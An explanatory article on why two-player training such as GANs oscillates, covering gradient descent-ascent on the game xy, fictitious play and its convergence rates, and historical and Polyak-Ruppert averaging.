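# Historical averaging and Polyak-Ruppert averaging as remedies for oscillation in two-player training

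## Why do two models trained against each other oscillate?

In two-player training, two models are trained together, each to minimise its own loss, and each loss depends on the parameters of both. With a single loss, gradient descent moves the parameters downhill until the slope is zero, but in two-player training the parameters often circle a solution without settling on it. Historical averaging and Polyak-Ruppert averaging both use past parameters to address this problem. Polyak-Ruppert averaging lets the parameters circle and returns the mean of the points they visited. Historical averaging, which dates from 2016, adds a penalty that pulls the current parameters back toward that mean. Both are related to fictitious play, an older procedure from game theory in which each player repeatedly responds to the record of the opponent's past moves.

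The best-known two-player setup is the generative adversarial network (GAN), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. A GAN has a generator, which turns random noise into samples (usually images), and a discriminator, which tries to tell generated samples from real ones. In the original formulation, one network's loss is the negative of the other's, so the game is zero-sum. GANs in practice usually depart from this formulation. Gidel, Berard and colleagues point out in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) that Goodfellow's group recommended a "non-saturating" variant, which gives the generator a different loss with stronger gradients early in training. This variant is not zero-sum, though it has the same stationary points.

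The usual target is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing only its own. For an idealised GAN, whose networks can represent any function, the only Nash equilibrium is a generator that reproduces the data distribution exactly and a discriminator that outputs zero on it, a score that indicates neither real nor fake. With real networks, the losses aren't convex and an equilibrium may not exist.

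In a zero-sum game there is a natural measure of how far a pair of strategies is from equilibrium. Write L(x, y) for the shared objective, which x minimises and y maximises. The duality gap at (x, y) is

(max over y′ of L(x, y′)) − (min over x′ of L(x′, y)).

The first term is the best y could do against the current x, and the second is the best x could do against the current y. The difference is what the two players together could gain by deviating, and it is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. (The loss values alone are a poor guide here, since a generator's loss can fall because the discriminator got worse.)

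The basic training method is gradient descent-ascent (GDA), in which x steps down the gradient of L while y steps up it. The players can move simultaneously, both using the old values, or alternate, with the second mover using the first mover's new value, and this choice matters a lot.

### The game xy

The smallest game that shows this oscillation has the objective L = xy, where one player controls x and the other controls y. The game is bilinear, meaning that the objective is linear in each player's variables. Its only equilibrium is x = y = 0. If x and y are each restricted to between −1 and 1, the duality gap is |x| + |y|.

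Start with infinitely small steps. The gradient of xy with respect to x is y, and with respect to y it is x, so

x′ = −y, y′ = x.

Combining the two numbers into one complex number, s = x + iy, gives s′ = −y + ix = i·s, whose solution is s(t) = e^(it)·s(0). Multiplying by i turns a vector through a right angle, so the state always moves at right angles to the line joining it to the equilibrium at the origin. Its distance from the equilibrium therefore never changes, and it circles the equilibrium forever, once every 2π units of time.

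Real training takes finite steps. Simultaneous GDA with step size η does this:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − η·yₜ, yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + η·xₜ, or in one line sₜ₊₁ = (1 + iη)·sₜ.

The squared length of 1 + iη is 1 + η², so every step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 + η². Alternating GDA changes one symbol. The update for y uses xₜ₊₁ in place of xₜ. Here are both from the point (1, 0) with η = 0.1:

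| Step | Simultaneous (x, y) | Squared distance | Alternating (x, y) | Squared distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 1 | (1, 0.1) | 1.010 | (1, 0.1) | 1.010 |
| 2 | (0.99, 0.2) | 1.020 | (0.99, 0.199) | 1.020 |
| 3 | (0.97, 0.299) | 1.030 | (0.970, 0.296) | 1.029 |
| 63 | (1.368, −0.006) | 1.872 | (1.001, 0.019) | 1.002 |

After about 63 steps, or one full lap, the simultaneous players are back in their starting direction but 37% farther from the equilibrium. After 1,000 steps they are about 145 times as far from it as at the start. The alternating players keep x² + y² − η·xy exactly constant, which confines them to an ellipse when η is below 2. Here their squared distance from the equilibrium stays between 0.95 and 1.05. When η is above 2, the curve is not closed and the iterates diverge.

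*Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras, 2019) proves the general version for any payoff matrix and explains the difference geometrically. The continuous path is a circle, and a simultaneous step moves along the tangent, so it lands outside the circle. Shrinking η over time slows this outward drift but can't reverse it, because every factor 1 + η² is greater than 1. Continuous GDA belongs to the same class of energy-conserving systems as planetary orbits and frictionless springs. Alternating GDA is the leapfrog method, which physicists use to simulate such systems without letting the energy drift.

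### Attraction and rotation in general

The same analysis works near an equilibrium of any smooth two-player game. If s now stands for all the parameters of both players, and the vector field v combines their update directions, then training in continuous time is s′ = v(s). Close to the equilibrium, v is approximately linear, and the eigenvalues of its Jacobian, the matrix of its partial derivatives, mostly determine how the parameters move. An eigenvalue a + bi contributes a motion that rotates at b radians per unit time and scales like e^(at), so it shrinks toward the equilibrium when a is negative and grows away from it when a is positive. For the game xy the eigenvalues are ±i, so the parameters circle the equilibrium without getting closer or farther away.

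With a single loss, v is minus the gradient and the Jacobian is minus the matrix of second derivatives. That matrix is real and symmetric, so its eigenvalues are real and plain gradient descent never circles a minimum. In two-player training, the rotation comes from the players' effects on each other, which have opposite signs in a zero-sum game.

Finite steps make the condition stricter. One step of simultaneous GDA multiplies the component with eigenvalue a + bi by 1 + η(a + bi). That component shrinks only if a is negative and η is smaller than 2|a|/(a² + b²). With a = −0.1, the limit on η is about 0.2 for b = 1 and about 0.002 for b = 10. Strong rotation therefore requires tiny steps even where there is some inward pull. *The Numerics of GANs* (Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger, 2017) attributes the poor convergence of GAN training to eigenvalues with zero real part and eigenvalues with large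 imaginary part.

### From xy to GANs

The oscillation in the game xy also appears in the Dirac-GAN, a minimal GAN introduced in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018). All the real data are at 0. The generator has one parameter, θ, and always outputs θ. The discriminator also has one parameter, a slope ψ, and gives a sample z the score ψ·z. Up to a constant, the objective is f(ψθ), where f defines the GAN's loss. If f(t) = t, this is exactly the game xy. With the original GAN loss, the eigenvalues at the equilibrium are ±i/2, so near the equilibrium the Dirac-GAN behaves like xy at half speed. Farther away, the continuous path is still a circle.

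Suppose the data lies at 0 and the generator's output lies to its right. The discriminator learns a positive slope, which drives the generator left. The slope keeps growing until the generator reaches the data, so the generator overshoots. The slope must then fall and change sign before the generator turns back, and the cycle repeats from the other side. Starting the generator exactly on the data doesn't prevent this if the discriminator's slope is nonzero, because no gradient there pushes the slope to zero.

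*The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (2025) applies a newer loss, which compares real and fake samples in pairs, to the same construction. The objective changes only by a constant, so training follows the same circles. However, Nagarajan and Kolter proved in 2017 that GAN training converges locally, for small enough steps, when the data and the generator's samples both spread smoothly over the whole space. The Dirac-GAN breaks that assumption, and Mescheder and colleagues argue that natural images probably do too, because they occupy a thin, low-dimensional part of the space of all possible pictures.

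Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019) measured whether GANs rotate in practice in *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*. They trained two kinds of GAN on a toy mixture, MNIST and CIFAR-10, then computed the largest eigenvalues of the Jacobian at the best parameters each run had found. The eigenvalues had large imaginary parts throughout, which indicates rotation. On the image datasets there was also attraction, so the motion is more like a spiral than a circle. With the non-saturating loss, the eigenvalues lay close to the imaginary axis. With a Wasserstein loss plus gradient penalty (which keeps the discriminator's slopes in check), they moved toward the attracting side.

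They also found that the generator typically ended at a saddle point of its own loss, so these points weren't even local Nash equilibria, yet the samples were good. This is a reason to be a little careful with the word "equilibrium" for real GANs. Training circles a point where the joint dynamics are stable, but each player might still be able to lower its own loss by moving alone.

### Three causes of wandering

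Training also uses minibatches, so each gradient is a noisy estimate. Add that to simultaneous GDA on xy and the update becomes

sₜ₊₁ = sₜ + iη·sₜ + η·ξₜ,

where ξₜ is random noise with mean zero and variance σ². On average the squared distance from the equilibrium goes from |sₜ|² to (1 + η²)|sₜ|² + η²σ². Three separate things keep the state away from the origin here:

- Rotation, from the factor i. It is there however small η is, and it would be there with perfect gradients.
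- Overshoot, the extra η²|sₜ|², which comes from taking a straight step along a curved path. It pushes the players out by about 37% per lap at η = 0.1 and about 3% per lap at η = 0.01.
- Gradient noise, the η²σ². It moves the players even if they start exactly at the equilibrium, and in this game nothing brings them back.

People often confuse noise, overshoot and rotation, which makes it hard to tell what a given fix is meant to address. Gidel and colleagues state that the oscillation "does not arise from stochasticity", so a bigger batch won't cure it. Alternating updates correct the overshoot in this game but leave the rotation unchanged. Polyak and Ruppert designed averaging to handle noise, but it can also handle rotation as long as the orbit stays bounded. A drag term, such as the historical averaging penalty, addresses the lack of inward pull.

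### What Adam changes

The usual optimiser for GANs is Adam rather than plain GDA. Adam steps along a running average of past gradients (the momentum) and divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient. Feng, Ou and Wang (2026), in *Understanding Dynamics of Adam in Zero-Sum Games*, proved that simultaneous Adam diverges on bilinear games for every choice of its settings. This is because, in their condition for convergence near an equilibrium, the largest safe step size is proportional to |a|, the size of the real part, which is zero in a bilinear game.

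Where there is some inward pull Adam can converge, but momentum works backwards. In minimisation, more momentum lets Adam tolerate larger steps. In games where the interaction between the players dominates, Feng and colleagues showed that less momentum does, including (down to a point) negative momentum, which subtracts part of the past direction. For eigenvalues −0.1 ± i, their formula puts the largest safe step at about 0.01 with momentum 0.9, 0.2 with none, and 0.55 with momentum −0.5. (These are effective steps. Near an equilibrium the gradients almost vanish, so Adam ends up dividing by the small constant that protects it from division by zero.)

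The theory assumes exact gradients, but their GAN experiments, which used minibatches, gave results consistent with it. They measured image quality by Inception Score, where higher is better. A residual network on CIFAR-10 scored 4.16 with momentum 0.5, 7.02 with zero and 7.09 with −0.3. The last two scores differ by much less than the run-to-run spread of about 0.3, so on that dataset nearly all of the gain came from dropping positive momentum. On STL-10, another image dataset, the same architecture scored 4.45, 6.45 and 7.18 respectively, which suggests that negative momentum can improve on zero momentum.

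### Two kinds of average

Since the optimiser won't reliably stop the circling, the remedies turn to the past. They need a running average m of the states s, and one stored copy of the parameters is enough to keep it:

mₜ = mₜ₋₁ + κ·(sₜ − mₜ₋₁).

Here κ is the rate at which m moves toward s, counted per step. Setting κ = 1/t gives the uniform average, in which every past iterate has the same weight. Setting κ to a constant 1 − β gives the exponential moving average, or EMA, which most people write as

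mₜ = β·mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)·sₜ.

In an EMA, the weight of an old iterate is multiplied by β at every step. With β = 0.9999, the value Gidel and colleagues used in their GAN experiments, an iterate from 10,000 steps ago still has about 37% of the weight of the newest one. With β = 0.9, the memory is roughly ten steps, or about a sixth of a lap in the game above. The uniform average weights all iterates equally, including those from the opening steps, when both players were still far from any solution.

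## What is fictitious play, and how fast does it find an equilibrium?

Fictitious play is one of the oldest procedures for finding the equilibrium of a zero-sum game. George W. Brown described it in a 1949 RAND Corporation report and published it in 1951. The game is a table of payoffs. The two players simultaneously pick a row and a column, and the column player pays the row player the number in that cell. A single row or column is a pure strategy, and a set of probabilities over the rows or columns is a mixed strategy. The expected payoff is linear in each player's probabilities, so the game is bilinear, like xy, except that the strategies have to be probabilities.

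In every round, each player does two things:

- Count how often the opponent has made each move so far, and treat those frequencies as the opponent's mixed strategy.
- Play the single move that earns the most against that mixed strategy (the best response).

The answer that fictitious play returns is the pair of frequencies, not the latest moves. Write s for the latest pair of moves, with a 1 for each move played and 0 elsewhere, and m for the pair of frequencies. Then

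mₜ = mₜ₋₁ + (1/t)·(sₜ − mₜ₋₁),

where each player's half of sₜ is the best response to the opponent's half of mₜ₋₁. This is the uniform average again, with κ = 1/t. The difference from passive averaging is that here the average determines the next move.

Modern accounts of fictitious play have both players update at once, but Brown originally had them update in turn and mentioned the simultaneous version only as a minor variant (Berger, 2007, *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*). For GDA on xy, alternating updates stay in a bounded orbit, while simultaneous updates spiral outward. The order matters less for fictitious play because the main convergence theorem covers both versions.

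### Rock-paper-scissors, round by round

Suppose a win pays 1 and a loss pays −1, and both players break ties in the order rock, paper, scissors. A move's score is the total payoff it would have earned against everything the opponent has played, so all moves are tied at the start. The game is symmetric and both players follow the same rules, so they always make the same move.

| Round | Both play | Times played (R, P, S) | Scores afterwards (R, P, S) | Duality gap |
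| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Rock | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, −1 | 2.00 |
| 2 | Paper | 1, 1, 0 | −1, 1, 0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | Paper | 1, 2, 0 | −2, 1, 1 | 0.67 |
| 4 | Paper | 1, 3, 0 | −3, 1, 2 | 1.00 |
| 5 | Scissors | 1, 3, 1 | −2, 0, 2 | 0.80 |
| 6 | Scissors | 1, 3, 2 | −1, −1, 2 | 0.67 |
| 7 | Scissors | 1, 3, 3 | 0, −2, 2 | 0.57 |
| 8 | Scissors | 1, 3, 4 | 1, −3, 2 | 0.50 |
| 9 | Scissors | 1, 3, 5 | 2, −4, 2 | 0.44 |

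The players then play rock for seven rounds. After round 9, paper is 6 points behind rock, and it gains one point each time the opponent plays rock, so it ties rock after six rounds and leads after the seventh. By the end of the next lap, paper is 12 points behind. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, gives the exact pattern. The runs have lengths 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and so on, and lap k ends at round 9k², by which point rock, paper and scissors have been played 3k² − 2k, 3k² and 3k² + 2k times.

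The players cycle through rock, paper and scissors forever. Each lap takes more rounds than the last, whereas GDA on xy, which also circles forever, takes about the same number of steps per lap. The frequencies of the three moves approach the equilibrium of one third each. They are 11%, 33% and 56% after 9 rounds, 22%, 33% and 44% after 36, and 31.1%, 33.3% and 35.6% after 900.

The speed follows from the scores. When a game is symmetric and both players make the same moves, the duality gap is twice the top score divided by t. In this run the top score rises by 2 per lap, so the gap at the end of lap k is 4k/(9k²), which equals 4/(3√t). Playing a hundred times as many rounds makes the gap ten times smaller. (Between those points it can rise, as it does in round 4.)

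### Robinson's theorem and Shapiro's rate

Brown conjectured that fictitious play works for every payoff table, and Robinson (1951) proved it in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*. After t rounds, the row player's frequencies guarantee a minimum payoff, and the column player's frequencies cap what the row player can get. The value of the game lies between these two bounds, and both converge to it. The theorem holds for simultaneous and alternating play and for any way of breaking ties. Robinson also remarked that alternating play seemed to converge faster in numerical examples.

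The proof is by induction on the size of the table. Let G be the duality gap multiplied by t, and suppose the claim holds for every smaller table made by deleting rows or columns. Then for any target gap ε, there is a window length t* over which G grows by less than ½ε·t* in any of those smaller tables. We then divide the rounds into windows of that length and consider two cases.

If some row or column is never a best response during a window, the players are in effect playing a smaller table, so G grows by less than ½ε·t*. If every row and column is a best response at some moment in the window, the scores must all be close together, because no score can change in one round by more than the largest payoff in the table, a. G is then at most 4a·t* at the end of the window, whatever happened before it. Adding the growth since the last window of this second kind shows that G is at most 4a·t*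 + ½ε·t, which is no more than ε·t once t reaches 8a·t*/ε.

Robinson stated no rate, but one follows from her induction. Building an m-by-n table from a single cell takes m + n − 2 steps, and each step multiplies the waiting time by something proportional to 1/ε, so the waiting time is of order (1/ε)^(m+n−2). Harold Shapiro concluded in 1958 that the gap after t rounds is at most of order t^(-1/(m+n-2)). For rock-paper-scissors this bound is t^(-1/4), while the actual rate is t^(-1/2). For a 10-by-10 table the bound is t^(-1/18), so halving the guaranteed gap takes about 262,000 times as many rounds.

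Robinson's theorem also assumes that the game is zero-sum. Lloyd Shapley found a 3-by-3 non-zero-sum game in which the frequencies never converge. A GAN with the non-saturating loss isn't zero-sum, so the theorem wouldn't cover it even if each player had only finitely many networks to choose from.

### Karlin's conjecture

In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the rate seen in rock-paper-scissors, t^(-1/2), holds in every zero-sum game. Numerical experiments supported the conjecture for decades. In 1998 Christopher Harris proved that a continuous-time version of fictitious play closes the gap at the faster rate of 1/t. He believed this result carried over to ordinary play in rounds, but the discrete steps slow the procedure down, as Markakis and Santorinaios (2026) recount in *Do Not Discretize, Optimize*.

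Constantinos Daskalakis and Qinxuan Pan found the first counterexample in 2014. In their matching game, each player names one of n options, and the row player wins 1 if the two agree. Best responses tie constantly, and Daskalakis and Pan broke each tie adversarially, choosing the move that would delay convergence most in the long run. The gap then shrinks only like t^(-1/n).

Many people suspected that ties caused the slow convergence. In 2021 Jacob Abernethy, Kevin Lai and Andre Wibisono confirmed this for this game by proving that a fixed order of preference among tied moves restores the t^(-1/2) rate. Their proof covers every game whose payoff table has positive entries on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A weaker form of the conjecture, in which ties follow a fixed rule or never occur, remained open.

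Wang refuted the weaker form with a 10-by-10 payoff table. Nine of the moves form three copies of rock-paper-scissors, and the tenth is played only in the first round, to set the initial scores. No ties occur after that round, so no tie-breaking rule can speed up convergence, and the gap shrinks like t^(-1/3).

In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the top score can rise only when the players switch moves. As laps get longer, the players switch less often, so the top score climbs more slowly and the gap falls as t^(-1/2). A game that converges more slowly needs to keep the laps short. In Wang's table, play stays inside one copy of rock-paper-scissors while the payoffs between copies push up the next copy's scores, until that copy takes over. It starts with scores like those from early in a rock-paper-scissors run, when laps are short. Phase k lasts a number of rounds proportional to k² and raises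 the top score by an amount proportional to k. After k phases, t is of order k³ and the top score is of order k², so the gap is of order 1/k, or t^(-1/3). The pattern starts early, with a first phase of 1,362 rounds.

### Arbitrarily slow games

Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono showed in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (November 2026) that fictitious play can converge more slowly than t^(-1/3). For every whole number k ≥ 2, they construct a game with (k+1)² − 5 moves per player in which the gap shrinks at exactly the order t^(-1/k). As in Wang's game, the first move is prescribed and every later best response is unique. The case k = 2 is rock-paper-scissors plus a set-up move, k = 3 has 11 moves and k = 4 has 20. No single exponent therefore guarantees a rate for all zero-sum games, although Robinson's theorem still ensures that fictitious play converges in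 each of them.

The construction is recursive. It embeds a game with rate t^(-1/k), the parent, unchanged in a larger table with rate t^(-1/(k+1)). In the step from rock-paper-scissors to k = 3, outer phase q runs through q laps of rock-paper-scissors, numbered q to 2q − 1. Lap 2q would come next, but extra moves return the scores to the pattern that starts lap q + 1, with all three scores higher by the same amount. Best responses depend only on the differences between scores, so the parent game then repeats earlier laps. Each outer phase takes on the order of q² rounds and adds on the order of q to the top score, which gives t^(-1/3) by the same sums as before.

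Two kinds of extra move do this. One is an endpoint move. Its payoff row copies the row of the parent move that leads at the start of each lap, plus a correction that depends on how much of the current bundle of laps remains. Its score stays just below the top score until the bundle is complete and then slightly exceeds it, so the players choose it exactly once. The other kind is a reset move. One group of these lowers all the parent scores, and a second group then raises them to the pattern for the next bundle.

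In a symmetric game, the entry for move i against move j is minus the entry for j against i, so the same entries determine how the reset moves change the parent's scores and how the parent's moves change the reset moves' scores. These entries must produce the right changes in the parent's scores and also keep the reset moves from being chosen before their turn. Abernethy and colleagues write both requirements as equations between polynomials in q, which can be solved with k + 1 reset moves in each group. Each enlargement adds 2k + 3 moves, which gives the total of (k+1)² − 5.

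They also formalised the construction in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The formalisation covers the starting game, the recursive step, the uniqueness of every best response after the set-up move, and the rate itself. AI models did a good part of the work. The group started in summer 2026 with two ChatGPT models (5.6 Sol and 6 Astra) and Gemini 4 Pro, which was still internal to Google, and first obtained a game with rate t^(-1/4). Further exchanges with ChatGPT helped them turn that game into the general recursion, which Gemini helped simplify. ChatGPT also assisted with the Lean code and the writing. The human researchers verified the proofs. A separate team at Google reached a similar result using its own system of AI agents, Cogentic.

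This slow convergence probably matters little to anyone using fictitious play in practice. The slow regime in these particular tables begins extremely late, because completing the first outer phase takes about 10^67 rounds for k = 4 and about 10^351 for k = 5. The simulations reach such numbers by verifying long stretches of play with exact arithmetic and skipping over them. The payoffs are also extreme, with entries up to about 10^45 in the k = 3 table when it is written in whole numbers. Abernethy and colleagues chose their parameters conservatively and don't suggest that such sizes are necessary. They also found a 7-by-7 game with rate t^(-1/3), and Wang's table has modest payoffs, so at least the slowdown from t^(-1/2) to t^(-1/3) doesn't require such extreme tables.

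In the new family, the convergence exponent falls roughly like 1/√n, where n is the number of moves, whereas Shapiro's bound allows 1/(2n − 2). Nobody knows whether fictitious play with a fixed tie-breaking rule can converge as slowly as that bound allows. There is also no general description of the games for which Karlin's conjecture holds.

Changing the weight 1/t can speed up fictitious play. Markakis and Santorinaios keep the best responses, but in each round they choose the weight κ that minimizes the duality gap of the new mixture. Without a lower bound on κ, this can get stuck, because the best κ is sometimes exactly zero. This happens on rock-paper-scissors, where their first implementation escaped only because of rounding errors. They therefore require κ to be at least some small δ. They prove a rate of 1/t with a constant that depends on the payoff table, and in their experiments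 on random games the new method beat ordinary fictitious play.

### Approaching a set without approaching a point

Robinson's theorem says that the duality gap goes to zero. If the equilibrium is unique, as in rock-paper-scissors, the frequencies must then converge to it. If there are many equilibria, the frequencies get close to the set of them but may keep moving along it. Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, proves that in some games they have to keep moving, under any tie-breaking rule. The title is broader than the theorem, which has these conditions:

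- Neither player has a strictly dominated move, meaning one that some alternative beats whatever the opponent does.
- The player's set of equilibrium strategies has positive measure. It is a solid region of the space of mixed strategies, not a point or a thin slice.
- Every strategy in that set gives every move a positive probability.
- The player's frequencies start outside the set, which is automatic for a player who starts with no prior record.

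Moon illustrates the mechanism with a small game in which the row player has two rows, (1, 0, 1/4) and (0, 1, 1/4). Let p be the frequency of the first row. The row player always gets 1/4 against the third column, and gets at least 1/4 against the other two when p is between 1/4 and 3/4, so every p in that interval is an equilibrium strategy.

Suppose p is above 3/4. The column player responds with the second column, which gives a payoff only to the second row, so the second row's score climbs until the row player switches to it and p begins to fall. By the time p enters the interval, the second row is strictly ahead. Inside the interval, the column player chooses the third column, which gives both rows the same payoff, so the second row's lead stays the same and the row player keeps playing it. Then p falls through to the other side, where the same thing happens in reverse. Each crossing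 triples the total number of rounds played, so p keeps swinging just as widely, but more slowly.

When payoffs are random draws from a continuous distribution, the equilibrium is unique with probability one, and the theorem doesn't apply. It is relevant to games whose payoffs have some exact structure, such as being whole numbers.

### Gradient descent as fictitious play

Fictitious play jumps to a best response, whereas neural networks train by gradient steps. In some games, large steps remove most of that difference. *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues, 2025) compares fictitious play with a form of gradient descent in which a player adds up each move's past payoffs, multiplies the totals by the step size η, and plays the mixed strategy nearest to the result. Equivalently, the player maximises total past payoff minus a penalty of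 |x|²/(2η), where x is the mixed strategy. As η grows, the penalty shrinks towards zero and the rule approaches fictitious play.

The nearest mixed strategy is a single pure move whenever that move's total leads every other by at least 1/η, which is 2 when η = 0.5. Gradient descent with a large constant step therefore plays pure moves, as fictitious play does, except near a switch between moves, where it mixes for a few rounds.

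Lazarsfeld and colleagues prove regret bounds for a family of generalised rock-paper-scissors games, with any number n of moves, in which each move beats one neighbour and loses to the other. The bounds hold when both players start from the same strategy. Regret is the payoff a player lost by not playing the best single strategy throughout. Fictitious play has total regret of order √T after T rounds, under any tie-breaking rule, which confirms Karlin's rate for this family. Gradient descent has regret of the same order from almost every starting point, provided the constant step is large enough. For both algorithms, the duality gap of the averaged strategies therefore shrinks like 1/√T.

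This goes against the usual advice, which is to take steps of about 1/√T so that the strategies change slowly. In the game xy, simultaneous GDA with a constant step spirals outward without limit, whereas probabilities are bounded, so these strategies reach the edge of the allowed region and cycle there. A large step gets them into that regular cycle. The result isn't known to hold for symmetric zero-sum games in general, and it concerns mixed strategies over a short list of moves, not neural networks.

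### Networks that answer a mixture of past opponents

The direct way to apply fictitious play to GANs is to store old networks and train each player against the other's stored collection. *Fictitious GAN* (Ge, Xia and colleagues, 2018) does this with one queue of past generators and one of past discriminators. The current discriminator learns to separate real data from the pooled samples of all the stored generators, and the current generator then learns to fool the stored discriminators on average. Each takes several gradient steps to get closer to a best response, then joins its queue. Only one network trains at a time, so the extra work is mainly running and storing the old ones.

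In a toy case, the data are coin flips that come up 1 a quarter of the time. If the two players take turns best-responding to each other's latest version, the generator alternates between always producing 0 and always producing 1. If each best-responds to the other's whole history, each version of the generator still produces only 0s or only 1s, but the mixture of all its versions converges to producing 1 a quarter of the time.

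Ge and colleagues prove in general that if every update is an exact best response, the mixture of all past generators converges to the data distribution, and the latest discriminator converges to a constant output of ½, which carries no information. The proof relies on the GAN objective being linear in the generator's distribution, so that a best response to a pool of generators is also a best response to one generator with the pooled distribution. To sample from the mixture, one picks a stored generator at random and runs it. The theorem doesn't cover averaging the generators' weights, which is a different operation.

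Their experiments depart from the theory because a few gradient steps aren't a best response and memory limited the queues to five models on the image datasets. On CIFAR-10 they report an Inception Score of 6.63 for DCGAN (a standard convolutional GAN of the time) with the fictitious method and 6.16 without it. For the version that uses class labels, the scores are 7.27 and 7.16, each with a spread of 0.10. Both baseline scores come from another group's paper. They also give a score of 6.72 for their own reproduction of DCGAN. That sentence is awkwardly worded, but read literally it means that the plain model beat the fictitious one. The evidence that the method improves images is therefore weak. Its most favourable result is that scores tended to rise as the queue grew, under two different training losses.

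Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016) had already tried something similar in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* and found no benefit. Their method trains the generator against a simulated future discriminator, several updates ahead. An appendix compares this with using past discriminators on a toy dataset of eight small clusters arranged in a ring. An ordinary GAN's generator moves from cluster to cluster on this dataset and never covers them all. Training the generator against an ensemble of the most recent discriminators did not visibly improve stability. They then kept the ensemble at five, and the further apart they spaced its members in time, the less stable training became, until the generator's samples left the plotted region.

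Their hypothesis, which they didn't test separately, is that a discriminator is accurate only where it has seen samples. Under this hypothesis, a frozen discriminator can no longer correct its errors elsewhere, so the generator moves into those regions and newer discriminators overcorrect.

Ge and colleagues later reported that Fictitious GAN, using the network structure from the unrolled GAN work, covers all eight clusters of a similar ring. Their result may differ from that of Metz and colleagues because Metz and colleagues describe an ensemble on the discriminator's side only. In Fictitious GAN the discriminator also trains on samples from past generators, so it has to stay accurate in the regions those samples came from, which would remove some of its blind spots. Nobody ran the two versions side by side, though, and Ge and colleagues also used a smaller ring and more gradient steps per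 update.

### What historical averaging borrowed

The appendix by Metz and colleagues files its experiment under "historical averaging", but it doesn't test the 2016 penalty of that name. The two techniques share the idea of using the past, and they do different things with it. The game xy, with x and y between −1 and 1, makes the difference concrete. In fictitious play the updates are

xₜ₊₁ = −sign(average of past y), yₜ₊₁ = sign(average of past x).

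Each player looks only at the average of the opponent's moves and jumps to the best answer. With historical averaging, simultaneous gradient training becomes

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − η·yₜ − ηλ·(xₜ − average of past x),
yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + η·xₜ − ηλ·(yₜ − average of past y).

Historical averaging, like fictitious play, from which it borrows, averages uniformly over the whole history and lets that average influence training. But each player responds to the opponent's current move with a small gradient step rather than a best response, and averages its own past moves instead of the opponent's.

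Historical averaging needs one extra copy of each player's weights, whereas Fictitious GAN has to store multiple whole networks. But under historical averaging, the discriminator trains only on the current generator's samples, not on earlier fakes. The penalty can only slow the discriminator's drift away from the weights it had when it last trained on those fakes. Robinson's theorem doesn't apply to historical averaging, because its proof requires every move to be a best response to the opponent's accumulated past moves. Any guarantee therefore has to come from analysing how the penalty pulls on the weights.

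## What does averaging the iterates guarantee?

Passive averaging does not change training, and two separate bodies of theory provide guarantees for it. Statisticians proved that averaging removes gradient noise around a single minimum. Game theorists and computer scientists proved that in zero-sum games, the players' average strategies can approach a Nash equilibrium even when play cycles.

The statistical theory goes back to 1951, when Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro proposed a way to find where an unknown function equals zero using only noisy measurements of it. Their procedure measures the function at the current point, moves in the direction opposite to the measurement, and takes smaller steps over time. When the measurement is a minibatch gradient, this is stochastic gradient descent.

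The step size is hard to choose because the best schedule near a minimum with curvature h (the second derivative of the loss) is 1/(h·t) at step t, and h is usually unknown. If the steps are c/t and c is too small, the starting error shrinks only like t^(-ch). When ch = 0.1, halving that error takes about a thousand times as many steps.

David Ruppert, in a 1988 technical report, and Boris Polyak, in a 1990 paper, avoided this problem in the same way. They let the steps shrink more slowly than 1/t, so that the iterates keep moving, and used their uniform average as the estimate. Polyak and Anatoli Juditsky proved the general theorem in 1992.

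### How averaging cancels gradient noise

Take the loss ½h·z², whose minimum is at 0. Its gradient is h·z, and each measurement adds noise ξ with mean zero and variance σ². With a constant step size, one update is

zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − η·(h·zₜ + ξₜ), which rearranges to h·zₜ = (zₜ − zₜ₊₁)/η − ξₜ.

Now average the second equation over the first t steps. The differences cancel in pairs, leaving only the first and last iterates:

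h·mₜ = (z₀ − zₜ)/(ηt) − (average of the noise).

The first term shrinks like 1/t as long as zₜ stays bounded, which here requires η < 2/h. The second term is an average of t independent draws, so its standard deviation is σ/√t. *Clipped or Unclipped?* (2026) gives the many-dimensional version, which has a more complicated remainder in place of the first term and is exact for every sequence of positive step sizes.

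A single noise draw ξ moves the iterate by −ηξ, and each later step multiplies the remaining displacement by 1 − ηh. Summed over all later steps, the displacement is −ηξ/(ηh) = −ξ/h, which doesn't depend on η because a larger step makes each disturbance bigger but shorter-lived by the same factor. With h = 1, η = 0.5 and σ = 1, the last iterate keeps fluctuating indefinitely with a standard deviation of 0.58, while the average of 10,000 iterates has a standard deviation of 0.01.

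The 1992 theorem extends this to many dimensions and to shrinking steps. Butyrin, Moulines and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Gaussian approximation for Polyak–Ruppert averaged linear stochastic approximation*, state it for the linear case, where the procedure solves A·z = b from noisy copies of A and b. Under the theorem's conditions, √t times the error of the average approaches a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance

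A⁻¹·Σ·(A⁻¹)ᵀ,

where Σ is the covariance of the noise at the solution. In one dimension this means a variance of σ²/(h²t), which is what the ideal 1/(h·t) schedule would achieve, and nobody had to know h. Dippon and Renz (1997), in *Weighted Means in Stochastic Approximation of Minima*, found a similar equivalence when the gradient itself has to be estimated. There, weighted averaging has the same asymptotic error as an adaptive method that estimates the curvature and corrects for it, in the manner of Newton's method.

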